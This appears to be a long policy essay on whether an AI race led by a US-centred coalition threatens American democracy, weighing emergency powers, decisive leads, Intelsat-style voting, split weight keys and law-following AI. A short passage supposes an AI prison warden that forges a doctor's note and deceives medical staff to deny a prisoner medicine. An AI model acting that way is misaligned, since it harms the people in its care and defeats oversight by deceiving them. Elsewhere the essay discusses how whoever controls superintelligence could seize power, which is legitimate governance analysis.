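| Cold War | The FBI secretly disrupted lawful political groups (1956) | The FBI shut the program down after its exposure (1971) | 15 |
| After September 11 | The National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' phone records in bulk (2001) | Congress ended the program (2015) | 14 |

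The open abuses ended within about five years, usually because the war was over or nearly over. The two secret programs lasted about three times as long and ended because people exposed them. In 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed its files to newspapers. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents to reporters. If AI had done Snowden's job, the phone records program might have lasted much longer. An AI race would also be more like the Cold War than either world war, with a lot of secrecy and no clear end to the emergency.

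Presidents have never given up some emergency powers. Every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the emergency that Carter declared over Iran in 1979. In 1976 Congress gave itself the power to end a declared emergency by a simple majority of both houses, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that method unconstitutional. Congress now needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Courts can still limit how a president uses emergency powers, as the Supreme Court did in its February 2026 ruling on tariffs.

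Rivalry has sometimes made the United States more democratic. In 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools partly because racial discrimination supplied "grist for the Communist propaganda mills". A coalition that claims to defend democracy would face some of the same pressure. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the country lowered the voting age to 18, partly because of the argument that anyone old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote. That argument depended on the army needing young people, and it would be much weaker if machines did the fighting.

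### The claim that superintelligence ends democracy by default

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would probably lead to a global dictatorship whichever country built it, even if the builders could make it do exactly what they wanted.

It assumes that liberal democracy needs a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage. This is broadly right, as the night in Seoul suggests. But habit and belief matter too, since losing candidates often concede without working out whether they could win a fight.

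The next premise is that whoever controls ASI can defeat any opposition. If DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built it and the head of the program decided to seize power, the president could send the army, but the ASI would defeat it. Congress could order DARPA to hand the system over, but DARPA could refuse. The premise may hold for AI that outperforms the whole country. It is much less clear for something like Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would still need electricity, spare parts and repair crews from outside, all of which the army could cut off. Much therefore depends on how quickly AI advances from that stage to outperforming the whole country, and whether it has robots by then.

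The argument also depends on one person or a small group controlling the ASI alone. Some readers doubted this. One thought that DARPA's staff would hand the system to the government, or that officials would notice what was coming and step in first, and cited Oppenheimer, who did not try to take over the country. The reply was that DARPA was only a stand-in for whoever builds ASI first. The reader is probably right that most project leaders would not attempt a coup, but democracy would then survive, in the essay's words, "by the grace of whoever controls ASI", and constitutions exist so that citizens don't have to rely on a leader's good character. The same reader, who is not American, added that more than 95% of the world's people would have no say even after an honorable handover to the US government.

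Goldstein and Salib challenge the idea of a single controller by pointing out that no institution has ever had uncontested military and economic dominance. They add that elections, separated powers and individual rights help prevent such dominance, and they see no obvious path to it if advanced AI emerges in liberal democracies.

Supporters of a decisive lead can't easily use this reply, because they want the coalition to have something close to that dominance. If AI could overpower China's armed forces, it could certainly overpower the federal marshals who enforce American court orders. They can still argue that the whole country would hold this power and no one person would command it. That depends on how the United States divides control of its AI, which the plans for a decisive lead mostly leave open.

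### How far ahead of other Americans

The essay allows for one exception if AI improves slowly. Many people would have to control AI at every step, and no new generation could be strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. A simple model shows how demanding this is. Suppose one project's AI gets *g* times as much done per chip as everyone else's in the country, and that strength is the number of chips multiplied by the work done per chip. The project then equals everyone else combined once it has 1/(1 + *g*) of the country's chips. In the table, *g* doubles with every six months of lead, an invented rate.

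| Project's lead over everyone else at home | *g* | Share of chips it needs to equal them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| 6 months | 2 | 33% |
| 12 months | 4 | 20% |
| 24 months | 16 | 6% |

Real conflicts are more complicated than this calculation, and defenders might have an advantage. But the calculation does not include China, so the danger to American democracy comes mainly from how far one group of Americans is ahead of the rest. A six-month lead over China with one secret project far ahead at home could be worse for American democracy than a two-year lead shared by five evenly matched companies.

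### What could keep the limits working

Competition between developers is the most obvious protection, and the leading American labs are still separate companies. Goldstein and Salib also think that private ownership would help keep the government responsive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that a state living off taxes on AI profits would, like some oil states, have little reason to represent its citizens. Goldstein and Salib reply that the theory of oil states applies to governments that own the oil and need few people to sell it. If citizens owned the AI, the government would depend on their taxes, and they could threaten to shut down production. Even if a single private company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government that would tax or seize it.

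This is a good answer for a country with private AI and working elections. It is much weaker for a country whose government owns or commands the best AI, as it would under Aschenbrenner's Project. A threat to shut down production also works only if the owners physically control the machines, as Anthropic did when it switched off two models in June.

Courts, legislatures and citizens could have powerful AI too. Fisher wants Congress to have models as good as the president's and as much computing power to run them. Congress's AI would read everything the executive's AI did and refer suspicious cases to a small group of lawmakers. This would be a real improvement, because a human inspector general can look at only a fraction of an agency's work. But Congress would also need the power to stop any abuses it found. Fisher would let it suspend payments for the executive's computing, but the Treasury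 makes those payments and answers to the president. A Congress run by the president's party also might not want to investigate him.

Slow adoption would give these institutions time to prepare. Armies and tax offices take years to replace their systems, so a country could have a decisive lead in the technology well before AI did most of its government's work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) gives reason not to rely on this delay. It compared AI systems across political regimes and found that the features that help authoritarian control, such as merged databases, too much trust in automation and gaps in oversight, did not correspond neatly to the type of regime. These features also did not necessarily require accurate or advanced AI. The Florida program is a small American example.

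AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders, as Aschenbrenner hopes, and the essay on superintelligence treats this as its other solution. A president would be least able to remove these refusals if nobody could retrain the AI, but then nobody could correct a mistake in how its developers defined democracy. One reader suggested having an obedient AI design the incorruptible one, but another pointed out that this only moves the problem to the obedient AI. Fisher's partial answer is to have AIs from several independent companies audit one another, starting while humans still do much of the building. A plotter would then need to corrupt all of them at once. This protection would also disappear if the companies merged.

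### Whether a wider lead makes the assumption less safe

A wider lead over China should reduce the fear that justifies secrecy and emergency powers, and give Congress time to write new limits. But it also leaves other countries less able to resist or penalize an American government that turned on its own citizens, and gives an ambitious leader more to gain from taking control.

The years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, provide evidence of both. A comfortable lead gave Congress time to create oversight. The 1946 law that cut off Britain also moved the bomb program from the army to a civilian commission and set up a powerful congressional committee to oversee it. But the same law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Nor did the lead stop the government from looking for enemies at home. In March 1947, more than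 two years before the first Soviet test, President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of federal employees.

For American democracy, how the United States widens its lead matters at least as much as how wide the lead becomes. Export controls on chips slow China without putting anyone in charge of all American AI, though the June order showed that they also give officials power over companies at home. Merging the labs, classifying their work and limiting access to a few hundred people might also widen the lead, but it would create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Aschenbrenner would take those steps and rely on existing checks and balances, but his plan would make those checks harder to use.

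A larger AI lead need not make it less safe to assume that the United States will stay a liberal democracy, but three conditions would have to hold. Several American developers would have to stay close to one another in capability. Congress, the courts and the opposition would need AI about as good as the president's. The army and the police would have to keep enough people in their ranks to refuse an unlawful order until the country had tested something that could replace them. The United States currently meets the first condition. Congress has not passed laws to secure the other two, and a president who feared losing the AI race would have reasons to give up all three.

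## How much of each strategy survives if the United States becomes illiberal

Congress hasn't passed the laws that would protect American democracy during an AI race, so supporters of a coalition should know which parts of their plans would still make sense if the United States stopped being a liberal democracy. One way to find out is to assume an illiberal United States, keep everything a strategy assumes about AI, China and chips, and see which recommendations still follow.

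How much of each strategy survives depends on how the United States becomes illiberal. A government could repress Americans while keeping its promises to allies. It could obey its own courts but coerce its allies. Or it could keep holding elections but make sure it can't lose them. A real government might combine these abuses, but they damage different parts of the strategies.

### Repression at home with the alliances intact

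Suppose a president uses AI to track the opposition and ignores the judges who object, but the United States keeps supplying chips and models to Japan and Germany. Most of the foreign policy in each strategy would still work. Allies would get their share of the benefits, and mutual defense would protect them from China as before.

The recommendations that give the US government stronger tools would no longer make sense. Aschenbrenner's Project would put superintelligence under the president's command, and the Hoover plan would give the government models built to do harm and the power to commandeer chips.

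The allies would also become suppliers to a repressive state. Amodei argues against selling the CCP "the tools with which to build an AI totalitarian state". If the United States were building one, then by the same argument ASML should stop servicing the machines that make chips for American data centers. But the allies would still need American protection from China, so they would probably keep supplying the United States.

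### Lawful at home but coercive abroad

There is already some evidence of the US government bargaining hard with its friends. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that President Trump believed his tactics would nudge Canada, Greenland and Ukraine to share minerals and other ingredients for AI, and that he saw a chance to use the American lead to bring countries onto US systems and get investment in American data centers in return. An OpenAI official called this a sophisticated strategy.

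Asking a customer to invest is ordinary business, but it becomes coercion when the customer depends too heavily on American models to refuse safely. Americans might notice little change, since their courts would still work and their government would still face elections.

A coercive United States would most damage the bargains in which other countries give something up. An ally would be foolish to abandon its own AI program in return for promised access. "Chips for Peace" would suffer too, because if the United States can withhold chips from countries that break safety rules, it can also withhold them over a trade dispute. Restricting China's chip supply would still make sense, but an ally would want to keep its own chipmaking machines and AI companies as insurance.

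### Elections the government can't lose

If voters could no longer remove the US government, that would undermine most of the reasons the plans give for American leadership. Aschenbrenner prefers democracy because it lets people correct mistakes, and Americans would have lost that ability. Amodei wants to prevent an authoritarian country from being the first to use AI to build ever better AI, and the United States would then be one of the countries to stop.

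The last column of the table lists what would still make sense under all three kinds of failure.

| Strategy | What it needs from the United States | Do its authors discuss failure? | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A lawful president; kept promises | Briefly | Lab security; chip controls |
| Amodei, 2024 | Restraint abroad; shared benefits | Hardly | Chip controls |
| Amodei and Anthropic, 2026 | New civil liberties laws; shared chips | Amodei does; *2028* doesn't | Chip controls; model testing |
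| Hoover plan | Lawful use of emergency powers | Only towards allies | Shared science; allies' own testing |
| "Chips for Peace" | Self-regulation; kept promises | Partly | Safety standards |
| US government policy | Steady supply | No | Mineral deals; ordinary sales |

US government policy would stay almost the same after repression or a rigged election in the United States, because it never required any country to be a democracy. This isn't a strength, since a plan can survive the loss of American democracy simply by doing nothing to protect it.

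The chip controls in the plans of Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic would still hold China back, whoever is president. But by widening the American lead, they would also leave an illiberal United States with fewer rivals able to resist it. Whether the controls would be worthwhile then depends on how the American government compares with China's.

### The case that a flawed United States is still the lesser evil

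The usual reply is that even a badly flawed United States would be better than the CCP. The strongest version of this reply compares how authoritarian each country already is, so it doesn't depend on Americans being unusually virtuous. Aschenbrenner points out that the CCP has put a million Uyghurs in camps, crushed a free Hong Kong and made Xi Jinping dictator for life. An American president who wanted that kind of power would still have to defeat the courts, 50 state governments, a hostile press and an opposition that has just won Congress. Freedom House gave China 9 points out of 100 in 2025. The United States could lose half of its current 81 points and still score far above China.

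Amodei, who ranks the CCP as the greater threat, sees no way to resist autocracies except by arming democracies with AI. In *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* (2025), Oscar Delaney expects that power in a world run by the CCP would stay with one or a few leaders. He argues that liberal democracies are better at taking new ideas seriously, so they are more likely to discover that their own values are mistaken. That would matter a great deal if whoever leads in AI can shape the future for centuries.

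In April 2025, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* by Tomás B. asked for an argument that AGI would be worse in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party than in those of the US government. One reader replied that censorship and state control of the media would probably make Chinese development less transparent.

These are good reasons to prefer the United States as it has been, but several of them depend on its being liberal. A government that jailed its critics wouldn't be open to new ideas, and one that classified all its AI work wouldn't be transparent. Without those advantages, the remaining reasons to prefer the United States are that its repression might be milder and that a country with a long democratic tradition has a better chance of recovery.

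The comparison should also be between the governments that would hold powerful AI, which may differ from today's. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, an essay from June 2026, notes that people fear either the United States or China could use AI to become more authoritarian. Delaney tentatively predicts that the CCP might become less repressive if its control were secure. So the gap between the two governments could narrow from both sides. It probably wouldn't close if the United States merely became repressive or started bullying its allies. But if Americans could no longer vote their government out, it would be much harder to tell which government was less bad.

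### What the reply supports

Even if the reply is right, it compares only a Chinese lead with an American one. It leaves out a world in which nobody has a decisive lead.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a decisive lead in AI is worth 80 if a liberal United States holds it, 30 if an illiberal United States does, and 20 if the CCP does, and that the outcome is worth 60 if nobody holds one. An American lead then has a higher expected value than a Chinese one, however likely the United States is to become illiberal. But it has a higher expected value than nobody having a lead only if the chance of that happening is below 40%.

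The lesser-evil reply is therefore a good argument for denying China a decisive lead, but justifying a decisive lead for the United States also requires an argument that this would be better than nobody having one.

People who talk about "winning" tend not to distinguish stopping China from dominating the world. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement reading "America Must Win the AI War" the day after President Trump's second inauguration. The investor Marc Andreessen had called Chinese domination "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. Trump has declared that America is going to win, and *Please don't win the AI race* summarizes the case for winning as a choice between unparalleled American dominance and handing the world to Beijing. Stopping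 China and dominating the world would be the same policy if those were the only two possibilities.

More careful writing also sometimes confuses parity with dominance. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind, so neither side has a decisive lead in capability. Yet Anthropic describes the result as an "authoritarian triumph". Its reason is that China could win through cheaper systems and faster adoption, but with only two scenarios, the paper leaves no room to consider whether a stable balance would be acceptable. In Senate testimony, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) called advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let the CCP "close the gap". Closing the gap would make China level with the United States, but China would have to go well beyond that to dominate anyone.

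Bauschard comes closest to a policy of denial. He agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, and wants it to keep enough military and economic strength to deter an attack. But he would judge whether it has enough by specific capabilities, not leaderboard rank. He would be much more concerned about a Chinese system that could attack American infrastructure in ways defenders couldn't detect or repair than about a Chinese model that scored slightly higher on a mathematics test, which he wouldn't consider a serious problem.

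By that standard, denial needs secure labs, good cyberdefenses, drones that can match China's, and enough control over chips to stop China from pulling far ahead. The United States is already well placed to do this because of its current lead in models and compute. A decisive American lead needs much more. The United States would have to widen its lead greatly, its military would have to turn that lead into weapons that nobody could resist, and other countries would have to stay behind.

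Supporters' best arguments for a dominant coalition are that it could restrain repression inside China, that its wide lead would leave time for safety work, and that the lead would give Washington leverage to negotiate. The first argument fails if the United States becomes illiberal, because it would then have little interest in anyone's civil liberties. It could still use the extra time and the leverage, but nobody could be sure that it would.

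### Whether a world without a leader could last

The main objection to accepting a balance of power, in which no one has a decisive lead, is that it might not last. If AI speeds up AI research enough, someone would soon gain that lead.

The earlier calculation changes a lot if the balance between the two countries is unstable. If American democracy has a 50% chance of failing, an American lead is worth 55 and a balance, in which neither country has a decisive lead, is worth 60. But if the balance has more than a one-in-eight chance of turning into a Chinese lead, the American lead is the better choice again.

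A close contest could also make both sides reckless, as Anthropic warns. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pressure is just as visible in China. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose post Zhang translated, expects AI to match his own specialist skills within a year. He keeps working on it because if he slowed down, other companies would build the same thing and end his career anyway.

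These worries are reasonable, but it isn't clear that a lead would resolve them. American companies have been ahead of China for years and have kept racing, largely against one another. A bigger American lead would also give China more reason to hurry. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether one dominant power makes the world safer. Some think war is most likely when a challenger catches up with the leader, a view that favors a wide lead. Kenneth Waltz thought two evenly matched powers were more stable, because each could watch and respond to the other.

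The Cold War gives some support to both sides. After 1949 neither superpower had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and for 40 years neither used them against the other. But in October 1962 a Soviet submarine came close to launching a nuclear torpedo while American ships were trying to force it to the surface. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on board, refused to agree to the launch. A 1% risk of disaster each year would add up to about a 33% chance of at least one disaster in 40 years. A balance in AI might be harder to maintain because AI systems, unlike bombs, could help design better versions of themselves.

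The United States and China could make a balance of power between them safer by agreeing to stop short of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the two countries that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while keeping today's safe uses of AI. Because neither side trusts the other, verification is central to the plan. The plan is therefore unusually robust to a change in American government, since inspectors can check a data center whoever is president. The Soviet Union was not a liberal democracy, but in 1987 it agreed to let American inspectors watch it destroy its medium-range missiles.

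Getting such an agreement would be very hard. A commenter on *Contain and verify*, an essay on how the US–China competition might end, argued that a ban on superintelligence would have to cover everyone on Earth. The commenter thought defending against a superintelligence would be as hopeless as playing chess against the best computer. A great deal of money is also at stake. Axios calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Liberal democracies don't always want inspections, either. Jordan Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, points out that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons that had taken a decade of work.

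If an agreement is out of reach, supporters of an American lead have a stronger case. They would still need to show that the lead would be more stable than a balance of power, and that the American government's use of it would produce better results than an uneasy standoff.

### Whether a bad government would be temporary

Another reply is that the United States might elect a bad government but wouldn't keep it. Presidents can serve only two elected terms, and most countries that have slid away from democracy in recent decades have at least partly recovered. The CCP, by contrast, has ruled since 1949. On this view, a few bad years under an American lead would be a much smaller risk than permanent rule from Beijing.

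Two historical cases support this reply. Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in India in 1975 and jailed her opponents, but she called an election in 1977, lost it and left office. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet held a referendum in 1988 on whether he should stay in power for another eight years. He lost and stepped down as president in 1990.

Powerful AI could help a ruler avoid the mistakes made in both cases. Gandhi expected to win, partly because censorship and fear had kept her from learning what voters thought. Pinochet also misjudged the public. After the vote, he asked his fellow commanders for emergency powers, and the head of the air force refused. A ruler who could analyze everyone's private messages would know not to hold a vote he was going to lose. If AI also ran the air force, he might not need its commander's consent to take emergency powers.

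A lead in AI could make a bad government permanent if, before it had to leave office, the government had AI good enough to find its opponents and replace officials who might refuse to help. It would also have to keep that AI from rivals at home and be far enough ahead that no foreign government could effectively help those rivals. Otherwise the next election would be much more likely to remove it.

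Timing therefore matters more than the average length of a bad government. Suppose AI makes a permanent takeover possible for only two years, until others have equally good AI, and one bad government lasts four years. If each period starts at an independent, random time in the next 20 years, the chance that they overlap is a little under 30%, even though the government is in office for only a fifth of those years. The start times might not be independent, though, because a president who wanted to stay in power would have good reason to speed up a secret AI project.

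Even a government that leaves office on time can do lasting harm abroad. Suppose a president who obeys every American court forces an ally to hand over its best AI company, then loses the next election. The new president could apologize and promise better treatment, but by then the ally's researchers might have moved to California, and its own AI program could be several years behind.

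## How a coalition could bind its leading member

A country that gives up something for the coalition, such as its researchers, needs protection beforehand because an apology from the next US president wouldn't bring them back. Some protection could come from penalties in the coalition's rules, shared control of the AI, American law, or AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Each should be judged by what happens when a US president refuses to comply.

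### Suspending a member that breaks the rules

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, has expelled one large member, Russia. It suspended Russia the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and expelled it within three weeks, after Russia had announced that it was leaving.

The Council had been much less firm after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Its parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegates' votes, and in 2017 Russia stopped paying its dues, about 7% of the Council's budget. In 2019 the assembly gave the votes back, although Russia still held Crimea. Expulsion also hurt ordinary Russians, who can't take their government to the European Court of Human Rights over anything it has done since September 2022.

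Under Article 7 of its treaty, the EU can suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of values such as democracy and the rule of law, but only if every other government agrees that the breach exists. The European Commission began the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018. Each country could count on the other to block the final step. Poland never lost its vote, and Hungary still had its vote seven years after its case began. The EU had more success when it withheld billions of euros from both countries, and both changed some of their laws on judges to get the money.

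NATO's treaty has no clause for suspending or expelling a member. A member that wants to leave gives a year's notice to the US government. The officers who seized power in Greece in 1967 withdrew the country from the Council of Europe in 1969 to avoid expulsion, but Greece stayed in NATO throughout their rule, probably because the alliance needed its territory.

These penalties work by taking away something the offender wants from the group. Poland wanted EU money, and the EU didn't depend on Poland for anything comparable. An AI coalition would depend heavily on the United States, so suspending it would hurt the other members at least as much. Suspension would also free the United States from the coalition's rules, as expulsion freed Russia from the court. Russia got its votes back by withholding 7% of a budget, and the United States could withhold far more.

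### How Intelsat limited American votes

The United States has accepted limits on its control of a strategic technology before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States set up Intelsat with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites.

Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each country was expected to use the satellites. This gave the United States 60.1% of the vote, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. For 14 kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. On a few of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so Europe alone could delay such a decision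 but not block it.

A permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), took effect in 1973 and capped any one board member's vote at 40%. That share was still enough to block any decision that needed two-thirds of the votes, so the treaty also allowed a decision to pass if all but three board members supported it, whatever their shares. The United States therefore needed three other board members on its side to block a decision. By 1996 its investment share was 19%, still the largest among 139 member countries, according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996).

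The treaty had an expulsion rule that applied to the United States. Each country had one vote in the assembly of governments, and two-thirds of those voting could decide that a member in breach be "deemed to have withdrawn". A country's telecommunications operator automatically lost its rights if it fell three months behind on its capital payments, so nobody had to propose a penalty.

Washington agreed to all this because it wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space and influence in poorer countries, and it didn't want AT&T to build a private network that served only rich countries. It also needed other countries to accept ground stations. The Europeans let the United States dominate the early years in return for a promise to renegotiate, because they expected the American lead to shrink.

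Forethought points out that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its AI lead to grow. Its allies should also be more reluctant in that case, since the United States could easily break a promise to renegotiate if it has a decisive lead by the time the talks are due.

Intelsat's treaty also exempted separate satellites that governments used only for national security, and militaries built their own. If an AI treaty had the same exemption, a president could obey every rule and still have the Pentagon build the most powerful models alone.

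### Joint control of the models

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note its author calls closer to work in progress, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project and hire one or more AI companies to build AGI. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

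Under the draft treaty, major decisions need two-thirds of the vote, and the United States holds 52%. The allies can therefore block major American proposals, but the United States can also block any major proposal it opposes. Enforcement counts as a major decision, so a president who broke the rules could veto the penalty.

So the proposal's physical controls matter more than its votes. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. If it proves technically feasible, Forethought would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders part of the key, so that any six could decrypt them together. Cryptographers have known how to split a key this way since 1979. They encode the key in a curve that takes six points to determine, and give each member one point. Five members together learn nothing about the key, because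 infinitely many such curves pass through any five points.

A US president would need the help of five allies to unlock the model, but the eight allies could unlock it without the United States. They could also run it, because half of the project's computing power would be outside American territory. The United States could still legally veto that deployment, but a government that had just broken the treaty would find it hard to insist on its veto.

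If each of the nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to misuse the model, the chance that at least six of them wanted to would be about 1 in 16,000. The real risk is higher, because political movements spread between countries, and governments that rely on American troops might go along with misuse they disliked.

Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centers, in case the US government tried to take over the centers. The switches would work only if American engineers couldn't disconnect them first, and a member country could threaten to use one in an unrelated dispute.

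Splitting the weights has limits too. Chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so soldiers who entered a data center while it was running might be able to copy the weights. The United States would also keep half of the computers and probably most of the researchers, so it could train a replacement. Joint custody would therefore protect the allies only temporarily, perhaps for a year.

It would also do little for Americans worried about their own government. The ban on outside training would end the competition among American labs that now keeps any one of them from getting far ahead. Concentration of power is one of Forethought's main hesitations about the plan.

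### Limits that Congress could set

American rules on the government's own use of AI come largely from the executive branch. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to keep people overseeing it. Its memo doesn't cover national security systems, and agency officials can waive the requirements. The Pentagon set its policy on autonomous weapons in a directive of its own. A president can have both the memo and the directive rewritten without Congress's approval.

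A law is harder to escape, particularly if it cuts off money. Congress ended funding for the bombing of Cambodia in 1973, and President Nixon stopped the bombing by the deadline. In 1984 Congress banned military aid to the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but officials in President Reagan's White House kept supplying them in secret, partly with money from arms sales to Iran. The operation began to be exposed in 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and got information from a captured crew member, which they could not have done if the plane had been a drone.

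Congress has also tried to hold presidents to an alliance. In December 2023 it barred any president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested that law. A similar law could let a president cut off allies' access to AI for 30 days but require a vote for anything longer.

If the government took over AI development, the project would also need internal checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should take over, but proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The board could refuse to let the project train a new model or give an AI system wider powers. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A worker with a safety concern could have a surrogate argue the case, so the project's leaders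 wouldn't learn who had complained. The project would also prepare a plan for responding to an internal power grab.

Many of these features are better suited to accidents than to a lawless president. For example, urgent warnings might travel through something like CRITIC, an alert system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. Within a year, it had cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Fast warnings to the White House would be very useful if an AI were escaping human control, but not if the president were causing the emergency.

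After the Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter, a president could probably also dismiss board members who obstructed him. The staff's power to pause may be the better protection, because a president can appoint a new board much faster than he can find people who understand the models.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

Cullen O'Keefe, who proposed "Chips for Peace", has also worked on a limit built into the AI itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes government work should be designed to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them.

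Human officials who break the law risk prison or a lawsuit, but an AI agent doesn't. Suppose an AI running a state prison forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine as punishment, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. If a human warden had done this, the prisoner could sue, and the state would probably pay. With an AI warden, there might be nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a "person" under the civil rights law, it deceived the medical staff, and the state itself may be immune.

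O'Keefe and colleagues would keep agents that don't reliably follow the law out of sensitive government jobs. Courts could cancel such agents' decisions, and Congress could require the government to run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents. A president could still order different chips, but that would take time and people would probably notice.

AI systems already seem good enough at law to make this plausible. In 2022 GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

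It is harder to settle who decides what the law requires. An AI that relied on its own reading might act on a conclusion that almost no lawyer shares. It could instead predict how a court would rule, disregarding the possibility of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court.

Presidents also claim the right to interpret the law for the people who work for them. According to NAFSA, an association for international education, a February 2025 executive order made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". If government AI had to accept those opinions too, a president could make an order lawful just by declaring it so. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard a prisoner. An AI that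 deferred to them would have accepted that advice, which the department later withdrew.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require government AI to reject the president's interpretation. If it couldn't, the design would fail against a president with cooperative lawyers.

Giving judges the final word creates a different danger, since one district judge could change how every government AI behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country, which would reduce the influence of any one judge's eccentric views.

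Participants at the 2025 workshop, a meeting of more than 40 scholars in Cambridge, raised other objections. AI might enforce rules more strictly than legislators intended. Its designers would have to choose whether it should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Some participants thought that treating the AI as the lawbreaker would draw attention away from the companies that built it. An AI weapon that was too cautious about the laws of war might fail to fire on a lawful target and endanger the soldiers relying on it.

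These objections are much weaker if the AI has to obey a short list of clear prohibitions rather than every law. An AI doesn't need a theory of legal interpretation to refuse to shoot peaceful protesters or to help a president who lost an election stay in office, and these are the cases where refusal would matter most.

### A president cuts off the allies

Suppose a president orders American companies to stop serving frontier models to Germany and Japan during a trade dispute. Existing law might well allow this, as the order of June 2026 suggested. The main export-control law also exempts such decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so the companies would have a weak case. The table assumes that each protection is the only one in force and that the president resists it.

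| Protection | First day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rules | Access ends | Members debate whether the United States broke the rules | They may have suspended it, but access is still off |
| Joint project | Allies run the shared model on their own half of the computers | Washington tries to copy or rebuild the model | Allies still have a model, but it may be well behind |
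| 30-day limit in law | Access ends | The order becomes illegal unless Congress approves it | Courts have probably ruled, and the president may or may not obey |
| Board over a government project | Access ends, unless the board controls deployment | The president replaces members who object | The new board approves the order |
| Law-following AI | Government AI helps carry out the order, which is legal | No change | No change, unless Congress or a court makes the order illegal |

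Only the joint project would keep a German hospital's AI running on the first day of a cutoff. The 30-day law is the next best option, but under it the hospital would go a month without the model, or longer if the president ignored the deadline.

Law-following AI works poorly here, partly because American law gives allies few rights. Combining it with the 30-day law would help, because government AI would refuse to enforce the order once it had expired. But a president needs very little help to cut off a service, since a frightened company can do it. AI that refuses orders is much better at stopping a government from acting than at making it keep a promise.

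Allies could get some of the joint project's protection at lower cost if American companies stored sealed copies of their models in German and Japanese data centers, to be opened if Washington cut off access without the agreed notice. Software buyers sometimes make a similar arrangement in case their supplier goes out of business. The copies might be six months old, but most hospitals could manage with them. Congress would have to protect the arrangement by law, because a president could otherwise use export controls to forbid it in advance.

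### What the protections would cost

Membership rules wouldn't slow development or expose models to theft. The US government could accept them fairly easily, mostly because they would do little to restrain it.

The joint project would have the greatest drawbacks. Forethought warns that bureaucracy could let rivals catch up, and that more participants would make secrets harder to keep. Intelsat's first agreements came two years after the American law that began the process, and the current lead over China is much shorter than that. Nine rich countries would also still be making rules for everyone else, an objection Jordan Ryan raises to Amodei's coalition in a Toda Peace Institute essay.

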